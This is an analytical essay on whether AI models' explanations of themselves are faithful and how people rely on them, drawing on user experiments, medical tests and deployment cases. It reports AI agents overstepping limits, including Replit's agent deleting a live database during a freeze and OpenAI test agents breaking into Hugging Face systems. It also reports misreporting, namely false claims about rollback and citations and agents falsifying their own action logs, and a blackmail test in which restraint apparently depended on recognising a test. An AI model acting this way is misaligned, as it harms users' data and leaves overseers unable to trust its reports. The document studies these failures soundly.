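For researchers who study the inside of a network, self-descriptions are useful mainly as hypotheses. A network has far too many components to test one by one, and a self-description can suggest where to start. A researcher can test the claim that a hint changed the answer by removing the hint, and a claim about an intermediate step by looking for that step in the activations and replacing it. In an example from Anthropic, a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" before the answer "8", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". If the model had explained that it first thought of a spider, the explanation would have passed this test.

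Internal checks can also show that a claim holds for a different reason than it seems. In a test scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the model never did so. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the patterns behind these words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. "I would not blackmail anyone" would have matched the model's behaviour in every normal run, but that behaviour may have depended partly on recognising a test. Suppressing activity can have side effects, so the result doesn't settle how the model would act in a real company, but it is a good reason for the company not to rely on the statement.

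Li and colleagues hold that where the stakes are high, people must always validate a model's account of itself with more rigorous methods, even after training. Many organisations can only do part of this. A bank that uses a commercial model over the internet can rerun an application with changed fields, but it usually can't see or change the model's activations. It depends on the developer, or an outside laboratory with access to the model's files, to test anything about the network's inner workings.

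## Experiments on how people respond to explanations and inconsistency

A bank employee who has no access to a model's activations must usually decide what to do with its answer based only on the answer itself, a few reasons and perhaps some links. Several research groups have tested how this kind of text influences people, most often by showing them right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

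### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs." Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a model's answer or submitting it as one's own. The two do not always go together, since a clerk who distrusts a model may still copy its answers because he has no time to check them.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Measuring it requires both how often users accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. A warning can reduce reliance while also making it less appropriate. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer responds appropriately to 80 of them. If a warning label makes her reject a random quarter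 of the answers, she rejects on average 5 wrong answers but also 20 right ones, and responds appropriately to only 65.

This also happens outside arithmetic examples. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Bo and colleagues in which interventions reduced overreliance on a model's advice but did not make reliance more appropriate.

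### Wrong answers from ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves.

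ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants still agreed with it in nine. It gave no answer in the remaining case. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average confidence was 6.15 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.97 when they accepted a right one, so they were no less confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 13 wrong answers, the true rate at which people accept them could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent.

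Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence if ChatGPT would make the same mistake each time.

Contradictions had the opposite effect when participants noticed them. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year of Tesla's first car, then changed it to 2006. The participant checked individual facts for three more rounds and reached the right answer. Checking sources also helped. Over both rounds, participants gave the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked a source.

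### Adding explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues next ran an experiment with 308 people and registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious model called Theta, without being told that it was right on four questions and wrong on four. Theta's answer came by itself, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. "Explanation" here means facts that support the answer, whether or not they reflect how a model arrived at it.

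The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. For right answers, it multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.60). The effect for wrong answers was not reliably different. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. The 6-point rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002).

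When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible from the start. On easier questions, people would probably catch more of a model's errors.

Links are not always the better choice. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and people accept its answers at the rates in the table. Someone who sees only sources then gives the right answer with probability

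0.734p + 0.318(1 − p)

and someone who sees only an explanation with probability

0.782p + 0.172(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.75. If the model is more accurate than that, explanations lead to more right answers overall, because they make people agree with it more often and it is usually correct. They also lead people to accept more of its errors. A quiz player would make that tradeoff, but a bank might not if a wrongly refused loan costs it more than a slow decision.

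Few participants used the links much. Of the 308, 189 never opened one, although each had four chances. When the answer was wrong, most participants who opened a link still submitted the wrong answer, but they were right more often (37.0 percent) than those who had links and ignored them (24.2 percent). People who open links may simply be more careful, which could explain the difference.

### Arguments for and against an answer

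Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five versions of the experiment, to judge whether the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

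| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Another model's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For the full chain of thought, it is 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9 percent. This figure is high partly because half of the answers were wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90 percent of the time, false trust with the full chain of thought would be about 7 percent.

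Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results only partly support this. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted right answers 21.0 points more often than wrong ones, and the gap was 20.8 points for people who saw the two-sided arguments. Compared with showing the answer alone, showing the chain of thought made people accept more right answers but hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted.

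People shown the two-sided version accepted wrong answers least often, 7 points less than people shown the bare answer. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Asking a model for the case against its answer is easy, so the idea deserves a larger trial.

### The feeling of understanding

Participants who saw an explanation also stated whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments, at 83.0 percent, compared with only 56.5 percent for the chains of thought. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments. It was given the problem and R1's answer and asked to explain why the answer was correct, but it had no information about how R1 had reached it. R1's chain of thought may not have been faithful either, but it was at least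 part of the input to the answer.

Participants accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they called the chain of thought helpful, but only 35.6 percent when they called it unhelpful. Their judgments of the answers were less accurate when they called it helpful (55.8 percent correct, compared with 66.7 percent). They judged each answer before rating the explanation, so some may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer. Either way, a reader's sense that she now understands the model is a poor sign that the answer is right.

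ChatGPT users had a similar impression in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues. Nine of the 16 thought its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers, especially when the response cited sources or went step by step. Three strongly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT was trained to give answers that "look like an explanation". The step-by-step format convinced several participants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's step-by-step account of carrying the 1 did not match what the network did.

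Truss and colleagues measured how much a language model's explanatory text can add to people's trust. They showed 128 people seven charts that explained other AI models' predictions, for instance about credit risk or heart attacks. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with a text about it by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a 5-point scale. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01, the same increase as if about a quarter of the ratings had gone up by one point and the rest had stayed the same.

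Trust rose in all seven scenarios, though not significantly in one. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but the effect among them was about the same (0.28 points). An earlier round with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o gave a similar result. Trust rose most among people who rarely used tools for explaining AI models.

Almost all of the added trust went along with higher ratings by participants of their own understanding. The researchers did not test whether people actually understood the charts better, or whether the predictions deserved more trust. Other features of the text may also have raised trust. The text for a chart that marks defects on circuit boards mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That sentence could increase a reader's trust in the prediction without improving their understanding of the chart, and this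 scenario was among those with the largest gains.

In this study, GPT-5.6 Sol described other models. A bank that adds a chatty explanation to its credit model should expect customers to trust the model somewhat more. A satisfaction survey would show the same rise if the explanation were wrong but well written.

### Contradictions inside one reply

Kim and colleagues checked Theta's explanations and found that three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

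Participants agreed with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers that had a consistent explanation and 69.7 percent of those that had a contradictory one (p = 0.002). Without any explanation, the rate was about 73 percent. A visible contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the extra agreement that an explanation brings, but did little more. Participants still agreed with most of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, even though the answer about Brazil appeared in the same paragraph as the figures needed to reject it.

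The contradictions had arisen by accident and affected only three questions, and people might have been less inclined to believe the wrong answers to those questions even without the contradictions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed this doubt by deliberately writing contradictions into the replies. They used the same questions with 604 new participants and wrote a consistent and a contradictory version of both the right and the wrong answer to each question. In one contradictory reply, participants read that scuba diving is possible at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that it is completely banned there.

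Agreement was 85 percent for consistent replies and 62 percent for contradictory ones. It did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. Participants could tell whether a reply was consistent, but the questions were too hard for them to judge whether it was true.

Before answering the questions, most participants had watched one of three videos, each up to five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, but none of the videos detectably changed how often people accepted Theta's answers. Overall agreement was between 74 and 77 percent in every group, including the one that saw no video.

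The video about machines, which described how a model generates text, changed which replies people accepted. Participants who saw it agreed with 87 percent of consistent replies and 57 percent of contradictory ones, a drop of 30 points, compared with 23 for all participants together. They seem to have paid more attention to whether a reply made sense, and they did not become more sceptical in general. Chen and colleagues want to see the result repeated with more natural messages, which is sensible, since the video had no such effect on overall reliance.

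Rejecting contradictory replies makes reliance more appropriate only if contradictions are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Chen and colleagues made them equally common in both, so a person who rejected every contradictory reply in their experiment would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. In the material Kim and colleagues used, only wrong answers contained contradictions. In real models, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers but also occur in right ones.

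Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It contradicts itself in 40 of the right answers (5 percent) and 50 of the wrong ones (25 percent). A user who sees a contradiction should raise her estimate that the answer is wrong from 20 percent to about 56 percent. That is a good reason to check the answer, but not to assume the opposite. The other 150 wrong answers contain no contradiction.

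### Ten replies side by side

The contradictions in the two large experiments were all within one short reply. Unstable self-descriptions mostly differ between replies, so a reader can notice the problem only if she sees several. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested how people respond when they see several replies. The researchers showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 reply to a question, ten replies to it, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each version, participants filled in questionnaires on trust, workload and how human-like the model seemed.

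The number of replies had no significant effect on any of the three. With 19 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Half of the participants also saw the ten replies first, so they already knew how much the model varied when they rated the single reply. This may have hidden a difference.

The interviews suggest another reason: people drew opposite conclusions from variation. One participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about," while another with the same puzzle found the different responses "very lifelike." A third pointed out that a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the wording, and a fourth thought the variety showed that the model knew a lot. If some people lower their trust and others raise it, the average can stay the same.

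Participants tended to welcome different answers when they asked for advice about work-life balance. That seems reasonable, because there is more than one good way to balance work and life. Welcoming different reasons for the same loan refusal seems less reasonable, but a reader who likes variety in advice may not notice the difference.

Consistent replies reassured people, perhaps too much. After seeing the same main answer ten times to a question about the density of Jupiter and Saturn, one participant concluded that the model was probably using a reliable source. Another said that with such consistent answers, "I wouldn't even check Google." Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if the model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one.

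Their own logic puzzle is an example. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer must be Clarissa. Of the ten replies printed in the paper, eight name Keira first and two name Clarissa first. Two of the eight then give reasoning that leads to Clarissa, without withdrawing Keira. A user who went with the majority of the first answers would be wrong, and would probably feel surer than someone who had seen only one reply.

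### When users see only one reply

Swoopes and colleagues note that chat interfaces typically show a single reply, which hides the variation. People therefore have less chance to see inconsistency that might make them doubt an explanation. At the rates given earlier for the loan model's reasons, three newly generated letters would not all give the same reason about 76 percent of the time, but an applicant who receives only one letter cannot notice this.

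A customer could ask the model again, but a fair check needs a new conversation and the original input, and she rarely has access to either.

Explanations also seem to make people less likely to ask follow-up questions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta. They did so 65 percent of the time when the wrong answer came alone and 28 percent of the time when it came with an explanation. They never saw a reply, so the experiment does not show how many contradictions they would have found, but a follow-up question is often what would have exposed the problem.

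People accepted wrong answers most often when the explanation was consistent. Setting the temperature to zero or training the model to agree with itself would hide contradictions from the bank's employees too, whether or not the reason it gives is true.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. A bank could run each loan application ten times and show the loan officer how often the model cited each factor. She would then at least know when the model's stated reason varies. But she might take "six out of ten" for income as proof that income was the reason, much as the students took ten matching replies as proof, so the bank should test the display on its own staff before relying on it. Readers would need such help most with long or technical explanations, because they are less likely to spot contradictions in them on their own.

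### From facts to stated reasons

The experiments on inconsistency varied what models said about Brazil, scuba diving or Keira's brother. None of these five studies showed people contradictory self-descriptions, such as one model giving two different reasons for the same refusal, and people may respond to those differently.

A reader can settle many contradictions about facts by redoing a calculation or checking a source. But if a model attributes a refusal first to income and then to credit history, she has no source to check, and the text doesn't show which explanation is right. She may not even see a contradiction, since both factors could have played a part. If a model rates its confidence at 90 and a minute later at 60, she may assume it has reconsidered, as a person might.

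The closest evidence is a study by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise. People who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. If that holds more widely, readers would miss most of the misleading self-explanations described earlier, which made up 6 to 9 percent of cases for most models in one large test.

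An experiment could address this gap by using decisions whose causes the researchers know because they built the decision rule themselves. They would show people either one stated reason for a decision, several matching reasons or several conflicting ones, with some of the reasons true and others false. Participants would then act on what they read, for example by advising an applicant what to change before she applies again. Asking only whether they trusted the model would not be enough, because an applicant who says she doubts the stated reason might still spend a year looking for a better-paid job.

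## Records of deployed systems asked about themselves

Participants in the experiments on reliance lost very little by accepting a wrong answer. People have also asked models about themselves when more was at stake, in situations involving a lawsuit, a company's data or a public controversy. In 2023, ChatGPT said that court decisions it had made up were real. In July 2025, a coding agent gave a wrong answer about what its own platform could restore. A month later, the chatbot Grok gave several explanations of why the social network X had suspended its account. In each case, the reply can be compared with some outside record.

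### ChatGPT on its own citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents against dismissal, and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed the resulting opposition on 1 March 2023. Six of the decisions they cited did not exist, according to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

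Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and in the Federal Reporter, a published series of court decisions.

The clerk of the appeals court named in "Varghese" confirmed that the decision was not authentic. No party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010, and the decision's docket number belonged to another case. Schwartz could have found the problem himself, since he knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. He testified that he had looked for the full text of "Varghese" and couldn't find it.

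ChatGPT's two replies agreed with each other and with its earlier citations, so a consistency test would have found nothing wrong. The replies were found to be false because they contained a claim that anyone with access to a legal database could check.

ChatGPT's false assurance to the lawyer, Schwartz, is well documented, but nobody has established that it led to a filing, and the ruling does not support that reading. Schwartz gave two accounts of the exchange. In an affidavit of 25 May, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before filing. In a declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in early May, when he already suspected that "Varghese" was not real.

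Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake decision. He accepted that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, but held that they must check what they file. He also wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

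### Replit's agent on what it could restore

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

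The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with rollback, a function that returns a project to an earlier state. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called rollback "impossible in this case" and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked when he used it.

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a description of the rollback function, apparently from Replit's documentation, which says that rollback includes "any database changes". The description also refers to the "development environment", so it may not apply to a database in live use, but rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The evidence for the deletion is stronger than the evidence for the wrong reply about rollback, because the company confirmed the deletion, while the reply is known mainly from Lemkin's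 own account.

The wrong reply did Lemkin little harm. If he had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or given up on the data. In this respect, wrongly saying that something is impossible is worse than wrongly saying it is possible, because users may never make the attempt that would expose the error. A user who gets such a reply should read the documentation or ask the company's support staff, then save a copy of the current state and try.

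Lemkin also asked the agent why it had acted as it did. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score the disaster, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

These replies read like a full confession, but Lemkin could check only parts of them. He could compare the agent's admission that it had broken his instructions with the instructions and the missing data. Its claim to have destroyed months of work overstated the damage, since he recovered the data. He had no way to check its claim that it "panicked", which is what a human engineer might say after the same mistake, much as a human poet might claim to have read a poem aloud. An apologetic tone can make a model's account seem candid even when, as here, part of it is wrong.

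Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback systems and add a planning-only mode. These changes did not depend on the agent's explanation. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whether or not anything like panic occurred. If Replit had taken the explanation literally, it might only have changed the agent's instructions.

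Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, instead of relying on it.

### Grok on its suspension

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Once the account was back, users asked why, and got these answers among others:

- Grok had stated that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, as quoted in RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025).
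- It had broken X's rules on "hateful conduct, stemming from responses seen as antisemitic", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X*.
- It had quoted American homicide statistics by race. BOOM's *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears* found this reason in a French post, while a Portuguese one suggested "bugs or mass reports".
- There had been no suspension at all, and a screenshot of it was fake. NDTV quotes this answer too.

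There is little evidence to check these explanations against. RTHK reported that there was no official explanation, although Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* says that X vaguely cited "inappropriate posts". Musk, who also owns X, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

Musk's posts confirm the suspension, so the denial was false, but they don't settle much else. Several of the other answers could be true together, like the different reasons for the loan refusal. For example, many users might have reported the statement about Gaza, and X might then have wrongly applied its rule on hateful conduct. Musk also had an interest in playing down a political explanation. His remark about what Grok knows is still plausible, because a model has no information about a platform's decision to suspend an account unless someone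 adds it to the model's input.

Castel could count contradictory accounts against Schwartz because Schwartz had typed the questions himself and could be expected to remember. Grok's contradictions, however, are not evidence that it was hiding the real reason, because it may never have had any information about that reason.

The main consequence was that news outlets published the replies. RTHK's headline connects the suspension to the Gaza row, although Grok is the report's only source for that connection. The Hill quoted a statement repeating this explanation, and X's press team did not immediately respond to The Hill's questions. A reader who saw only one of these answers could easily have concluded that X had punished a political opinion. That may be what happened, but Grok's answer is very weak evidence for it.

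A journalist who asked Grok again in another language would have learned within minutes not to rely on its first answer. Gizmodo did better by reporting that Grok had given at least three contradictory answers, which readers could verify from the posts. Even if all the answers had matched, a journalist would still have needed confirmation from X.

### Why such cases give no error rate

These three cases show that deployed systems can give confident, false accounts of their output, their abilities and their history. The consequences here ranged from a few hours of unnecessary alarm to a court penalty. The cases do not show how often systems give false or accurate accounts of themselves.

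News reports don't show how often systems are wrong, because they cover failures and leave out correct replies, such as an agent accurately telling a user that he can restore a file. Ten published failures could come from 1,000 questions with a 1 percent error rate or from 20 questions with a 50 percent error rate.

Systems have also changed since Schwartz used ChatGPT in early 2023. An assistant that searches a legal database before answering can do better on his question, though a lawyer should then rely on the search result and open the decision.

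A company can estimate its own system's error rate by recording every reply of a certain kind and checking a random sample. If it checks 200 replies about what the system can restore and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1.5 percent. That might be low enough for routine questions, but the company should still require a recovery attempt before accepting a claim that data is gone for good.

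News reports also rarely include the evidence needed to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reporting relies mostly on public information, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browser history. It recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. These would help separate causes in the system, its context and the agent's handling of the task. In the Replit case, the word "panicked" describes a cause in the agent's handling of the task, while access to a live database is a fact about the system.

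### Agents' written accounts after the Hugging Face incident

Investigators had much more material after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) published a technical report. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

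The outside researchers based their account on about 1,300 transcripts, which contain the agents' actions and chains of thought, and a separate store of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Much of their work was matching the two by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They did not question the agents afterwards, and they could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

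The researchers also used this matching to check how complete the records were. They looked for the action behind each of 100 randomly sampled messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

A chain of thought written during the event is better evidence than a later explanation like Grok's. Comparing it with the agent's messages and actions can show whether the agent did what it wrote that it would do, but not whether it wrote down every reason.

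The logs were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had deliberately falsified some records of actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, or around 90. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They saw no successful attempt to edit a transcript afterwards, but could not rule one out. Investigators checking an agent's account against a log therefore need one that the agent cannot change.

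The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Other copies of this model had taken part in the incident. The model's analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and included serious mistakes. It once missed a large amount of data, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. The researchers did not notice the model deliberately lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

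Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the AI analysts' explanations were often overconfident and that the team checked the most important claims by hand. He still thinks the team got a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, such as whether the agents knew their actions were unwanted. His understanding of events changed greatly when OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit, and more explanations of the earlier transcripts might not have had the same effect.

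Outsiders have less evidence. OpenAI allowed the three researchers to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase others. The forum post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning. Readers of that report therefore cannot compare its conclusions with what the agents wrote.

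OpenAI has since begun monitoring its agents' chains of thought, the tools they access and the actions they take much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances. A transcript can't show this because it records only what happened, and the agent's own answer would be a prediction of a kind that models make poorly. Investigators would have to rerun the model in a safe copy of the situation with the circumstances changed, which they cannot do if the developer has withdrawn the model from research.

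## Stated reasons in medicine, credit and public decisions

The outside researchers at OpenAI read the agents' reasons to reconstruct what had happened. Clinicians, loan applicants and judges use reasons for other purposes. Some of these require a faithful reason, while others require only a sound argument that someone can check.

A doctor can check a model's stated reason for a recommendation against the patient. If the model recommends an ECG because of an irregular pulse, she can feel the pulse and use her training to judge whether it justifies the test. If it does, the recommendation is sound even if something else in the record produced it. But she needs a faithful reason to decide how far to trust the model with other patients, because its reliability with them depends on what it responds to.

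When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant uses the stated reason to correct a mistake or contest the refusal. If the bank cites an unpaid debt, she can prove that she repaid it. She needs the reason to be faithful, because if the debt played no part in the decision, her proof won't change the outcome, however sensible the reason sounded.

Whether a court needs to know the actual reason for a decision depends on the rule it applies. If the law grants a housing benefit only to people with savings below a fixed limit, a judge can check the savings without knowing how an official or a model reached the result. If the official has discretion, the judge needs the actual reason, because a refusal based on ethnic origin can be unlawful even when a lawful ground was also available. In 2019, the US Supreme Court sent a decision to add a citizenship question to the census back to the government because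 the evidence did not match the Commerce Secretary's stated reason.

### Tests of explanations for clinical answers

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions from MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. The models included GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma (which Google fine-tuned on medical text), and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. With each answer, the model listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers asked every question ten times, repeated it in three other wordings, and then removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time.

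The answers were fairly stable. On average, 73 to 96 percent of a model's ten runs gave the same answer. The cited concepts were much less stable. The researchers divided the number of concepts that two lists share by the number that appear in either list, so two lists of five with one concept in common score 1/9, or 0.11. The models' averages ranged from about 0.03 to 0.14. Differences in wording may explain some of this instability, since "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" can name the same finding.

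Removing a concept that a model had cited changed its answer in only 23.3 percent of cases. The rate was 21.2 percent when the model's answer was correct and 39.8 percent when it was wrong. Models were also less sensitive to removals on questions they answered consistently (a correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and then justify them with plausible medical language.

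Much of this pattern has two simpler explanations. One is that a correct diagnosis often rests on several findings. A patient with a fever, a cough, crackling lungs and a shadow on the X-ray still has pneumonia if someone deletes the cough from the notes. A good doctor would cite the cough when it is in the notes and make the same diagnosis when it isn't. The loan refusal with two sufficient causes presents the same problem.

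The other explanation is chance. As in hint tests with a single run, an answer that already varies between runs may change after a concept is removed, even if the removal had no effect. Models' answers vary more on questions they get wrong, which would raise the score for wrong answers without making their explanations more faithful. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removal can over- or underestimate how much a model uses a concept, so their 23.3 percent does not mean that the other 76.7 percent of the cited concepts were false reasons.

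In one of the paper's worked examples, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts, three of which counted as causal. Two of the three were DiGeorge syndrome itself and an underactive parathyroid gland. In the paper's summary of the case, these are conclusions drawn from the baby's symptoms, not findings in the notes, so it is unclear what the software removed.

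Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models answered 86 to 92 percent of them correctly. When the researchers blacked out the content of one reasoning step in the question and asked again, the answer changed only about 10 percent of the time. This result has the same two possible explanations as Bolla and colleagues' result, but redundancy probably matters more here because the models were more accurate.

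The paper also claims that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. For ChatGPT, the share of wrong answers that removals corrected was 28 percentage points higher than the share of right answers they spoiled. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones. Its accuracy fell by 2 points after removals, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

The hint test in the same study gives clearer evidence. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT still chose the hinted answer 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases with a wrong hint, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The study identified mentions by searching for certain phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones.

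Not every irrelevant feature had such an effect. Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models would favour option B after seeing three example questions whose correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1 to 2 percent of cases.

Neither study detects when an explanation leaves out an influential clinical finding, an omission that matters in a clinic. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) looks for such omissions by comparing how much a change in each clinical concept affects a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mention that concept. The study collected 50 responses per question, which makes it much easier to separate real effects from chance.

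GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.18 to 0.77. A score of 1 would mean that its explanations cited concepts in proportion to their influence. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27 and GPT-4o scored 0.13. One of these two models rarely mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although it was among the strongest influences on the model's answer. A doctor who checked every reason in an explanation that omitted the patient's mental state would not have learned of its influence.

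All three studies used exam questions, which supply the relevant findings in one paragraph and have one correct answer. In a real patient record, findings can conflict or be missing. The models tested are also older than those hospitals could buy today. The effects may therefore be larger or smaller in a clinic, but hospitals can use the studies' tests on their own systems.

### A correct diagnosis and a correct account of it

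A model can diagnose a patient correctly without giving a faithful account of how it reached the diagnosis.

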